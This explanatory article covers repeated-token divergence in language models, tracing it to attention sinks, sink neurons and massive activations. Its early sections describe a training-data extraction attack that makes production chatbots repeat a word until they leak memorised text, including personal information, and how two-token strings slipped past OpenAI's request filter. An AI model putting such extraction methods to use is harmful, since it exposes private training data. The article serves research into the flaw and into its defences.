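# Why language models fail to repeat one word: repeated-token divergence and attention sinks

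## The failure, and what is needed to understand it

Repeated-token divergence is a failure in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is asked to repeat one word and starts repeating it but then produces unrelated text. Much of that text is meaningless, but in some models a small share of it copies the training data word for word, which makes the failure a privacy problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the way these models treat the start of a text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Models direct a large part of their attention to the first token, and a long run of identical tokens triggers the same mechanism.

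### The discovery in 2023

Several groups found the failure independently. According to Breitenbach and Wood (2024) in *Bye Bye Bye*, their company, Dropbox, first saw it in April 2023, when a security review showed that repeated character sequences could make OpenAI's models disregard their instructions. In July, a team from Google DeepMind and five universities found that the resulting text was sometimes training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and then published.

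In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a single word forever. The model did so correctly several hundred times, then began producing other text, often nonsense and occasionally a copied passage. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team needed another way to identify copied text. They merged four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched it exactly. News articles written after the collections closed shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, excluding quotations, and the team doubled that figure to set a strict threshold.

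With 200 US dollars' worth of queries, the researchers recovered over 10,000 unique memorised examples. The longest was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. The true extent of copying was probably larger, because when they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online but only 70 in their own dataset.

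The same model had looked safe under an older test. When it was prompted with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage. Prompting it to repeat a word raised that rate about 150-fold. The older test had missed text that the model had already memorised. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5% of cases. The related model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, did so in 75%.

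Repeating "company" drew out memorised text more than 164 times as often as repeating "know". The difference arose partly because some words made the model diverge less often, and partly because the text that followed divergence contained less training data. Explaining why the model stops repeating a word is therefore not enough to explain why it outputs memorised text.

### A failure tied to tokens

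The best clue came from comparing words with different numbers of tokens. How a word divides into tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that turns text into a list of numbers for the model. Breitenbach and Wood give the example of "accomplishment", which is one token in GPT-4's vocabulary when it follows a space and three when it doesn't.

Nasr and colleagues ran this test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI published its output probabilities. They measured how likely the model was to continue repeating each of 40 different words. For one-token words, the probability fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand. Both tasks look the same to a human reader, so boredom with a silly request, or a learned reluctance to carry it out, is a poor explanation. The team wrote that "we do not have an explanation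 for why this is true". A. Feder Cooper, a member of the team, wrote "We are not sure why this worked" about the attack as a whole in a doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024).

Some two-token strings are exceptions to this rule. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood used one to make GPT-3.5 diverge and produce text from a programming tool's manual, including a run of 43 matching tokens. Another led GPT-4 to produce a passage of Genesis. They found one of these strings by chance and wrote a script to search for more, so the cases do not show that two-token repeats fail often. Cooper's thesis is more careful, stating that single tokens almost always lead to divergence, while sequences of two or three are "more variable".

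### The end-of-document guess

Nasr and colleagues guess that a long run of one token makes the model drop the user's request and start writing web text afresh, an effect similar to that of the special tokens that mark document boundaries in training text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers join all documents end to end, put these markers at the boundaries, and cut the result into pieces of equal length. The text before a marker usually has nothing to do with the text after it, so the model learns to "reset" there, ignoring the earlier text and predicting the opening of a new document. Users can't cause a reset with the marker itself, because OpenAI prevents them from typing it.

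The supporting evidence comes from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that also diverges. Its counterpart to the marker is the beginning-of-sequence token, or BoS, which comes before the text. The team fed the model one token many times in a row and looked at the last layer's query vectors, which determine what each token attends to. As the repeats went on, these queries rapidly approached the query of BoS, while queries from ordinary text did not.

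This evidence is suggestive but limited. LLaMA 7B diverged without emitting training data, so the measurement bears on why a model stops repeating the word, not on why it leaks training data. Two tokens with similar queries can also lead to different predictions, because a query is only a projection of a token's internal state. One of Dropbox's observations, based on the model's output alone, fits the guess. When Breitenbach and Wood placed 16,000 copies of a token between two questions, GPT-3.5 ignored the first question, much as if a new document had begun after it. Neither result explains how a run of ordinary words comes to resemble a marker.

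### The record since then

The 2023 paper reported that, of the commercial models tested, the attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), showed that it also worked on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which yielded 23 training examples. The count for ChatGPT was 27,171, for the same 200 dollars as before. Every open model tested also diverged, at very different rates.

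OpenAI responded by filtering requests. By November 2023 it was rejecting prompts that repeated one token many times, and ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported. Dropbox's two-token strings got past the first filter, and OpenAI widened it within days of receiving Dropbox's report in January 2024. These filters screen requests without changing the model, so the conference version describes the particular attack as patched and the general problem of divergence as still present.

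Two later tests measured how often models diverge. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave 500 repetition prompts to LLaMA 2 70B, which stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Some of these responses contained memorised text, and others drifted into meaningless content. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test of Google's own models with 3,750 prompts, spread evenly over 125 single-token characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time and the Gemini 2.5 family about 59%. Only about 0.2% of the text emitted after divergence counted as memorised, and the memorised text was often boilerplate code or web content.

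The drop from 69% to 59% is weak evidence that the problem has been fixed. When the Gemini models did not diverge, it was often because they refused or misunderstood the request, so those cases are little help in judging whether they could have kept repeating the word. The Gemini and LLaMA rates also can't be compared, because the tests used different prompts. Divergence was common and leakage was rare up to July 2025, when the Gemini figures were published, but few such measurements exist, so the divergence rate in more recent models is largely unknown.

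### Inside the model

These models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. The vector's norm is its length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

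A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It consists of many units called heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the hidden state of every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key determines how much attention $i$ pays to $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d'}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_{\text{proj}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

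Here $d'$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ is a matrix that maps the result back to the size of the hidden state. The first formula is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The head's output before the final projection is therefore a weighted average of value vectors. Even if no earlier token is relevant, the weights must still add up to 100%, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

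The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Because the first token has nothing before it, it is the only token that always gives itself a weight of exactly one in every head, whatever the scores. The models that Yona and colleagues examined have no other direct label for "first". They encode position by rotating the queries and keys, but not the value vectors. A score therefore depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the text.

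The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the hidden state, and the strength of its response is its activation. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state, so a single neuron with a very large activation can change a token's norm. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers ablate it (set its output to zero) and observe what changes downstream.

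### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in 2023 while trying to make models handle long streams of text efficiently. To save memory, a model can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This works until the model drops the first few tokens, when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, jumps by orders of magnitude. Also keeping just four initial tokens prevents this jump. Those tokens carry almost no meaning, so the model must use them for some other purpose.

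Sinks seem to take up attention that a head doesn't need to place elsewhere, because the softmax makes its attention weights add up to one. Gu and colleagues found sinks across the language models they examined, including small ones, even when the input was random tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attention paid to it adds little to the output. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one, no sinks appeared.

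The first token is the usual sink, but the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists strong delimiters and words with little meaning. Sinks tend to coincide with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a token's hidden state that give the token an enormous norm. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing where the network normalises its hidden states, and concluded that they appear together largely as a by-product of current designs. A large norm is therefore a good sign that a token is a sink in today's models, but a token can have one property without the other.

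Yona and colleagues claim that the first attention layer marks the first token of a text, and that a few "sink neurons" in an early layer respond to the mark by giving the token a very large norm, which makes it an attention sink. The first layer treats a long run of one token like a first token, so the same neurons inflate the norms of the repeated tokens. These tokens then draw abnormal amounts of attention, which makes the model diverge from its task. Yona and colleagues propose a patch that holds a sink neuron at its ordinary level, but they don't explain why the text that follows is sometimes memorised.

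## How a model marks its first token and turns it into an attention sink

Yona and colleagues worked mainly on LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered here from zero. Layer 0 marks the first token, and layer 1 contains the sink neurons. From about layer 2 onwards, other tokens attend heavily to the first token.

### Marking the first token

In LLaMA-2, only the causal mask can mark the first token. Yona and colleagues observed that queries and keys in layer 0 are nearly at right angles, so a token matches itself poorly. The heads therefore put more weight on other tokens, and the paper calls them "other token detectors". If a token scores 0 with itself and 3 with the one token before it, the softmax gives about 5% of the weight to the token itself and 95% to the earlier one. But the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its output consists entirely of its own value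 vector, while a later token's output comes mostly from other tokens. The same is true of any token in first position, whether or not it is BoS.

After this attention step, a flat boundary separates the hidden states of first tokens from those of later tokens. Gate neuron 912 in layer 0's feed-forward network separates the two groups perfectly, because its weighted sum of a state's entries falls on one side of a threshold for first tokens and on the other side for later ones. Finding such a boundary already in the trained model is more telling than fitting a new one, since researchers can often fit a boundary between two groups of vectors with thousands of entries. This shows that the information is available, but not that layer 1 uses it.

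Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They changed the attention mask so that a token in the middle of a text, at index 10, could attend only to itself, and left the other tokens' attention unchanged. The isolated token immediately became a new sink in LLaMA-2 7B, so a token doesn't have to be at the start of the text to become one.

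Li and colleagues instead attribute the mark to averaging. A later token's output averages many value vectors, so it varies less than a single value vector does. When the team fed the model random tokens, the output at the first position varied far more from text to text than the output at later positions. They then moved the output $o$ of the token at index 10 further from the typical output $\mu$ by replacing it with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$. As they raised $\lambda$, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not have this effect, so size alone is not the trigger. Heads that favour other tokens would sharpen the contrast between first and later tokens, but averaging may be enough to create it.

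### Finding the sink neurons

A feed-forward neuron in LLaMA-2 takes two readings of the hidden state and multiplies them. If $x$ is the state, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights and $w_j$ is its output vector, then neuron $j$ adds

$$\text{MLP}_j(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\; w_j$$

to the state. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. The product in front of $w_j$ is the neuron's activation.

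Yona and colleagues calculated this vector for each neuron with BoS as the input, ranked the neurons by the vector's length and kept the top few as candidates. They then set the candidates to zero and ran the model on text in which tokens such as "the" and "dust" repeated 1,200 times. In the intact model, both BoS and repeated tokens had extreme norms. The ablation greatly reduced both. The same procedure turned up one or two sink neurons in each of four models:

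| Model | Sink layer (counted from 0) | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

The ablation is good evidence that the large norms depend on these neurons. Part of the result follows from the definition, because a candidate counted as a sink neuron only if removing it shrank the norms of repeated tokens. But the candidates were chosen for their effect on BoS and could have failed this test. The definition also doesn't imply that just two of the more than 10,000 neurons in the LLaMA-2 layer would have such a large effect on the norms. The experiment measured only norms, so it doesn't show how the ablation affects attention or the model's text.

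Li and colleagues found neuron 7890 in a different way, by searching layer 1 for neurons with unusually large input weights. When they ran random text through the model, only the first token activated this neuron strongly. Most entries of its output vector are close to zero and a few are large, including the one for coordinate 2533, so a strong activation produces extreme values, called massive activations, in just those few coordinates.

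The same pair of numbers appears in research on compressing models. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) places LLaMA-2 7B's "super weight", a single parameter on which the model's performance depends, at coordinates (2533, 7890) of an early feed-forward layer. Removing one such weight can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Setting neuron 7890 to zero also removes this weight's contribution, including at BoS, so the ablation is useful for testing the circuit but would make a poor repair.

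### How the norm becomes so large

Sun and colleagues traced the same process in the Llama and Qwen families and worked out its algebra. They number each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so attention blocks are odd and feed-forward blocks are even. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear at block 4, which is the feed-forward network of the second layer, the one Yona and colleagues call layer 1. This network contains neuron 7890.

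Because the first token's weight on itself is always one, its attention reduces to a fixed linear map:

$$\text{output}_1 = \Big(\sum_{h} W_{\text{proj}}^{(h)}\, W_v^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's state, $h$ runs over the heads, and $W_v^{(h)}$ is the matrix that head $h$ uses to compute value vectors. The matrix in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so the same transformation applies to the first token of every text. Sun and colleagues found that this transformation turns nearly all tokens towards one direction, $s$.

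The feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. For these tokens SiLU barely changes its input, so a neuron's activation is roughly the product of its two readings. In the neurons that matter, the two sets of input weights point almost the same way, which makes the product close to a square. Coordinate $k$ of the block's output is then approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

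where $d$ is the number of entries in the state and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. Doubling $\cos\theta$ quadruples the output. The multiplier $\lambda_k$ is very large for only a few coordinates, and they all share nearly the same direction $s$. This is why the same few coordinates become massive together, in nearly fixed proportions.

To test whether position matters more than meaning, Sun and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) developed massive activations. The lowest share among the seven models was 98.4%, in two Qwen 2.5 models. The same tokens rarely had massive activations later in a text. Most exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had barely changed during training. These results support Yona and colleagues' view that the circuit responds to any first token,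 not just BoS.

Full stops and line breaks later in a text can also develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that in early layers many heads make such a token attend mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. The token is then nearly as isolated as a first token, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it.

Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the extreme values persist through the middle of the network. In Llama 2 7B, they last until block 62 of 64, which cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

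A sink neuron builds a massive activation efficiently, but models can also build one in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different feed-forward blocks. The usual design reached a peak activation of 3,818. The peak was 688 with a single linear layer in place of each block and 637 with extra attention layers. These peaks were lower because the two designs built up large values gradually over many layers. Attention sinks formed in every version.

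### Why other tokens attend to it

According to Yona and colleagues, the high-magnitude hidden state attracts attention in later layers. This leaves out a step. Before a head computes queries and keys, the network normalises the state, rescaling every token's vector to the same length:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Normalisation removes the state's norm but preserves the imbalance between its coordinates. For example, if a made-up state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, normalisation makes the large entry about 64 and each of the others about 0.06, so little remains of what distinguished this token from others.

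Massive activations occur in the same coordinates and in nearly the same proportions, so tokens that have them look almost identical after normalisation. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between these tokens, where 1 means the same direction. The tokens' keys therefore barely change from one text to the next, and a head can learn queries that match this key in any text. Within a layer, only the heads that have learned such queries show a sink.

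Two other results confirm that direction matters more than size. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter than other tokens' keys, which on its own would lower the attention score, but the score is high because the angle between the first token's key and other tokens' queries is small. In Sun and colleagues' training runs, turning off weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, raised the peak activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. A very large norm is thus one step in forming a sink in these models, but increasing it beyond a certain point adds little.

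### How far the circuit carries over to other models

The introduction to Yona and colleagues' paper presents both stages as common to many models, but the limitations section describes the first attention layer's behaviour as "unique to LLaMa2". The evidence from the other three models concerns the large norms and the sink neurons, so the heads that favour other tokens are best treated as a finding about LLaMA-2. Each model could mark the first token without such heads, because the mask isolates that token in all of them.

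Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that massive activations emerge abruptly at a single layer in models of different sizes and families, and that sinks appear in the next layer. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activations emerge at layer 7, which is deeper than in LLaMA-2, but the order of events is the same. Qwen3-4B has no BoS token, so its massive activations can't come from a special start token with a fixed vector.

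GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, produces a sink through a different circuit. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's input, so the first token is labeled directly. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the vector for the first position with the one for the second. Average attention to the first token fell from 56% to 2%, whereas erasing the token's identity left it at 56%. They also traced the sink to a constant term in GPT-2's queries. Many newer models lack this term but still have sinks. Different circuits can therefore produce sinks, so a finding about LLaMA-2's neurons needs to be checked in each new architecture.

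### What sinks are for

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BoS), which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. This supports the idea that sinks take up unneeded attention.

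*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a simple task of this kind requires a sink. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it meets a trigger and output zero everywhere else. If a head spreads its attention over ordinary tokens while outputting zero, it must shrink their value vectors to almost nothing, and then it can't output their average at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task accurately must therefore put nearly all its attention on BoS at every non-trigger position. A model whose attention weights need not add up to one can solve the task without a sink. The proof covers simplified models with no feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show that every sink in a real model is necessary.

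Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit of sinks, which is that they protect against over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' states can become too similar to tell apart. A sink with a short value vector slows this mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' states much more when the researchers removed BoS. Larger models, which have more layers, also had more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

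The Gemma test is hard to interpret, because removing BoS may harm a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BoS always as the first token. When they removed it, the sink vanished and the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without BoS formed a sink on whatever token came first.

The two accounts are compatible, since a head that adds nothing also does no mixing. The evidence on training length is harder to reconcile. Barbero and colleagues predicted that training on longer texts would produce more sinks, and in models of 120 million parameters they found almost none at 128 tokens and many at greater lengths. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the share of heads with a sink stayed between 42% and 46% whether the maximum length was 256 or 4,096 tokens. The share fell to 13% when training counted only predictions beyond the first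 1,024 positions. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Their models were about sixty times larger than Barbero and colleagues' and trained on twenty times as much text, so the difference in results may come from scale. Neither set of runs settles which benefit matters more.

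## Why a long run of one token sets off the same circuit

The circuit responds to a token whose attention output is its own value vector, which is always true of the first token. A token deep in a run of copies can attend to hundreds of earlier tokens, but they all have the same value vector. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, whatever the weights, so the token's output is almost what it would be if it were the only token.

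In ordinary text, each token after the first averages different vectors, which partly cancel and make the attention output shorter. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the first layer's attention output in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. Repeated copies of one token don't show this decline because their vectors are identical and don't cancel. This explanation also fits the finding that models can keep repeating words of two or three tokens, since the average of the tokens' alternating value vectors matches none of them.

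### A run with nothing before it

In a model with rotary position encoding, if the whole text is one repeated token, every copy ends up with exactly the hidden state of a first token, including its massive activations. Gu and colleagues proved this one layer at a time. The copies enter the network as identical vectors, because position affects only the queries and keys. Their value vectors are therefore identical too, so the first layer's attention returns the same vector at every position. The feed-forward network then has the same input everywhere and gives the same output. The copies leave the layer still identical, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

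When every token has massive activations, no single token stands out as a sink. In a model with no position encoding, each of $t$ copies receives an attention weight of exactly $1/t$. With rotary encoding, the weights can vary with distance, but Gu and colleagues showed that they all fall towards zero as the run grows. Their sink score is the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In LLaMA-2 7B, the score was 92% on natural text and 0% on one repeated token.

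Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, measured the norms of value vectors. In Qwen3-4B, the first token of an ordinary sentence had a norm of 0.46, and the next 14 tokens had norms between 2.6 and 4.8. When the input was one word repeated, all 15 norms were about 0.46. BLOOM, which encodes position by lowering attention scores in proportion to distance, showed the same pattern. In ordinary text, its first token had a norm of 0.15 and later tokens had norms of 5.0 to 8.8, but in repeated text every copy had a norm of 0.13.

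Two models in these studies kept their sink on repeated text, and both break an assumption of the argument. GPT-2's position vectors make the copies differ from the start. The other exception is gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. It adds a learned constant to the softmax's denominator, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than one. If each copy contributes $e^s$ and the constant is $c$, the total weight on $t$ copies is

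$$\frac{t\,e^s}{t\,e^s + c}$$

This total grows with $t$, so the attention output is longer for later copies and the model can still tell positions apart.

### A run after a prompt

In the attack, an instruction and usually BoS come before the run. These tokens have different value vectors, so the average no longer equals the repeated token's value vector, but their share of the average shrinks as the run grows. Yona and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. Let $S_n$ be a text of $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, and let $S^*$ be $x$ alone. As $n \to \infty$, the hidden state of the last token in $S_n$ converges to the hidden state of the single token in $S^*$. The theorem applies to position encodings that act only on queries and keys and stay within fixed limits, as rotary encoding does.

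For one layer, the proof is short. Let $a_j$ be the weight that the last copy gives to prefix token $j$, $v_j$ that token's value vector, and $v$ the value vector of $x$. The copies share whatever weight the prefix doesn't take:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{j \le k} a_j v_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j \le k} a_j\Big) v$$

A token alone would have the output $v$. Subtracting this leaves only the prefix's contribution:

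$$\text{output} - v = \sum_{j \le k} a_j\,(v_j - v)$$

If $r$ is the norm of the longest value vector, each difference $v_j - v$ has a norm of at most $2r$. The weights need a bound too, which comes from Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Let $\delta$ be the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. Even the highest-scoring token competes with at least $n$ tokens whose scores are at most $\delta$ lower, so its weight can't exceed $\exp(\delta)/n$. Adding up the $k$ prefix tokens gives

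$$\lVert \text{output} - v \rVert \le \frac{2rk\exp(\delta)}{n}$$

Since $r$, $k$ and $\delta$ don't depend on $n$, doubling the length of the run halves the bound. The feed-forward network can increase the remaining difference by at most a fixed factor, so the output of the whole layer also converges.

Suppose the prefix has three tokens. If all tokens have equal scores, the prefix's share of the weight is $3/(3+n)$. Heads in LLaMA-2's first layer favour other tokens over copies of the same token, so the prefix's share is probably larger. In the last column of this table, each prefix token's score is 3 higher than each copy's, which raises the share to $3e^3/(3e^3+n)$.

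| Copies | Prefix's weight, equal scores | Prefix's weight, scores 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 86% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.7% |

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and its bound is too loose to show how long a run must be in practice. When Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the heads. For three prefix tokens, that caps their combined weight at about $890/n$, which has no effect until the run passes 890 copies. For the head with the largest $\delta$, 14.8, the run would need nearly eight million copies. Actual weights can fall much sooner, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which the prefix tokens have the highest score and every other token has the lowest.

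Dilution affects real models at moderate lengths. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Alternating ones and zeros made the task easier. Barbero and colleagues also proved that repeating a text's last token once more changes the final state less and less as the text grows. Models store numbers with limited precision, so at some length they can no longer represent the difference.

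### From one layer to many

The induction proof for a full network has a gap. Yona and colleagues assume that the two last-position states are close after some layer, and conclude that they are close after the next one because a layer can increase a difference by at most a fixed factor. But attention reads every position, and $S_n$ has $n + k$ positions while $S^*$ has one, so closeness at the last position alone doesn't determine the next layer's attention output.

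Because of the causal mask, each copy has the same state it would have if the text ended there. If the theorem holds up to a given layer, then all copies after some number $N$ have states within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the lone token's state. We can treat the prefix and the first $N$ copies as one longer prefix. Since $N$ is fixed once we choose $\varepsilon$, the combined weight of these positions, which is at most $(k+N)\exp(\delta)/n$, goes to zero as the run grows. Nearly all the attention then falls on copies whose states are close to the lone token's, so the next layer's output converges too. The theorem therefore holds at every layer, although deeper layers may need longer runs.

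As the run grows longer, the model's next-token probabilities approach those it would give if the whole text were that one word, so the influence of the instruction to repeat the word approaches zero. At least for very long runs, this gives a mathematical basis to Nasr and colleagues' guess that repetition makes the model start afresh.

### How many repeats real models need

Yona and colleagues looked for this convergence in LLaMA-2's first layer. They placed 500 copies of one word ("cat", "dog", "the" or "bla") after BoS and a short prefix, and compared the attention output with the output for that word alone. The outputs converged within the 500 copies. At layer 1, where the sink neurons are, the norm of the repeated tokens rose with the number of repeats until it was similar to BoS's. The norms followed the same pattern in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

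Yona and colleagues report that creating a sink took 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The theorem can't predict these numbers, because they depend on the scores in each head and on how closely a state must resemble a first token's before the sink neurons respond strongly. The counts are also only a rough guide, because each is a single number for a whole model and different words converge at different rates.

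In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks, and Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors must be involved. Since the theorem applies to every token, the runs may have been too short for these words, or the words may not develop massive activations even when they come first. The second explanation is unlikely, because Sun and colleagues tested the LLaMA-2 vocabulary and found that nearly every token develops massive activations in first position. The first is more plausible, but nobody has shown why these words would converge more slowly than "the".

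### Isolating the cause

A long run of one token changes many things about a text at once. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in five models, measuring sinks with Gu and colleagues' score, which runs from 0 to 1. They first moved BoS to the 16th position of 64-token texts. LLaMA-2 then had two sinks, scoring 0.76 at BoS and 0.92 at the first position. BoS and the first position can therefore each produce a sink without the other.

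To study position alone, they removed BoS. In one test, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as Li and colleagues had done with a token in LLaMA-2. In another, they gave the first token's key a random position code, so the rotation no longer marked it as first. The table gives the affected token's sink score before and after each change.

| Model | 16th token, normal | 16th token, attending only to itself | First token, normal | First token, random position code |
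|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.007 | 0.840 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.922 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.037 | 0.151 | 0.034 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.000 | 0.509 | 0.817 | 0.793 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.734 | 0.755 |

Isolating the token created a strong sink in four of the five models, and the token's hidden state developed massive activations. Isolating it in only the first three layers produced about 90% of the full effect, while isolating it in middle or late layers produced almost none.

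In LLaMA-2, isolating the token in the first layer alone raised its score only from 0.007 to 0.024. This complicates Yona and colleagues' account, in which the first layer marks the token. The token apparently has to stay unmixed in the next layer or two as well. A long enough run meets this condition because its averages become nearly pure in every layer. This requirement may also help explain why LLaMA-2 needs about 1,000 copies to create a sink even though its first layer clearly converges within 500.

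Mistral responded weakly, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its reliance on BoS itself. Removing BoS from Mistral 7B v0.3 cut its sink score from 87% to 2%, while in Llama 3.1 8B the score fell only from 94% to 89%. They argue that Mistral learned this reliance because its attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens, so the first token often falls outside that window during training. Yona and colleagues did find large norms on repeated tokens in Mistral, but they tested an earlier version that had also been through instruction tuning. It is therefore unclear how far the isolation account applies to Mistral.

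### Repeats without forced attention

Kiya and colleagues then used repeated tokens to keep the value vectors unmixed without editing the attention weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, a text of one repeated token developed massive activations at every position, while attention stayed spread out. At 64 tokens, the first token's sink score was zero in all five models, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' proof. These results show that a token can develop massive activations without concentrating its attention on itself, as long as its attention output is unmixed.

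When Kiya and colleagues placed a single different token in the first, second or third position of a 64-token run, the effect ended for later positions. Massive activations appeared at the first token, or at the copies before the different token, and subsided after it. The first token became a sink again, with scores of 0.68 to 0.80 in LLaMA-2. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 behaved similarly, but the effect was weaker in Mistral and nearly absent in Pythia.

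The runs behind this result were probably too short to test the theorem's implication that copies after a different token should eventually behave like first tokens again. In LLaMA-2, the first token was still a strong sink, with a score of 0.73, in a 256-token run that began with a different token. Yona and colleagues' count for the same model is 1,000 repeats.

### What the copies do to attention

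Yona and colleagues report that copies of "the" in LLaMA-2 receive about as much attention as a normal first token. That can't be true of each copy in a long run, because the attention weights must add up to one. If 1,000 copies have equal scores, none can receive more than 0.1% of the attention, though together they can still draw attention away from the prompt.

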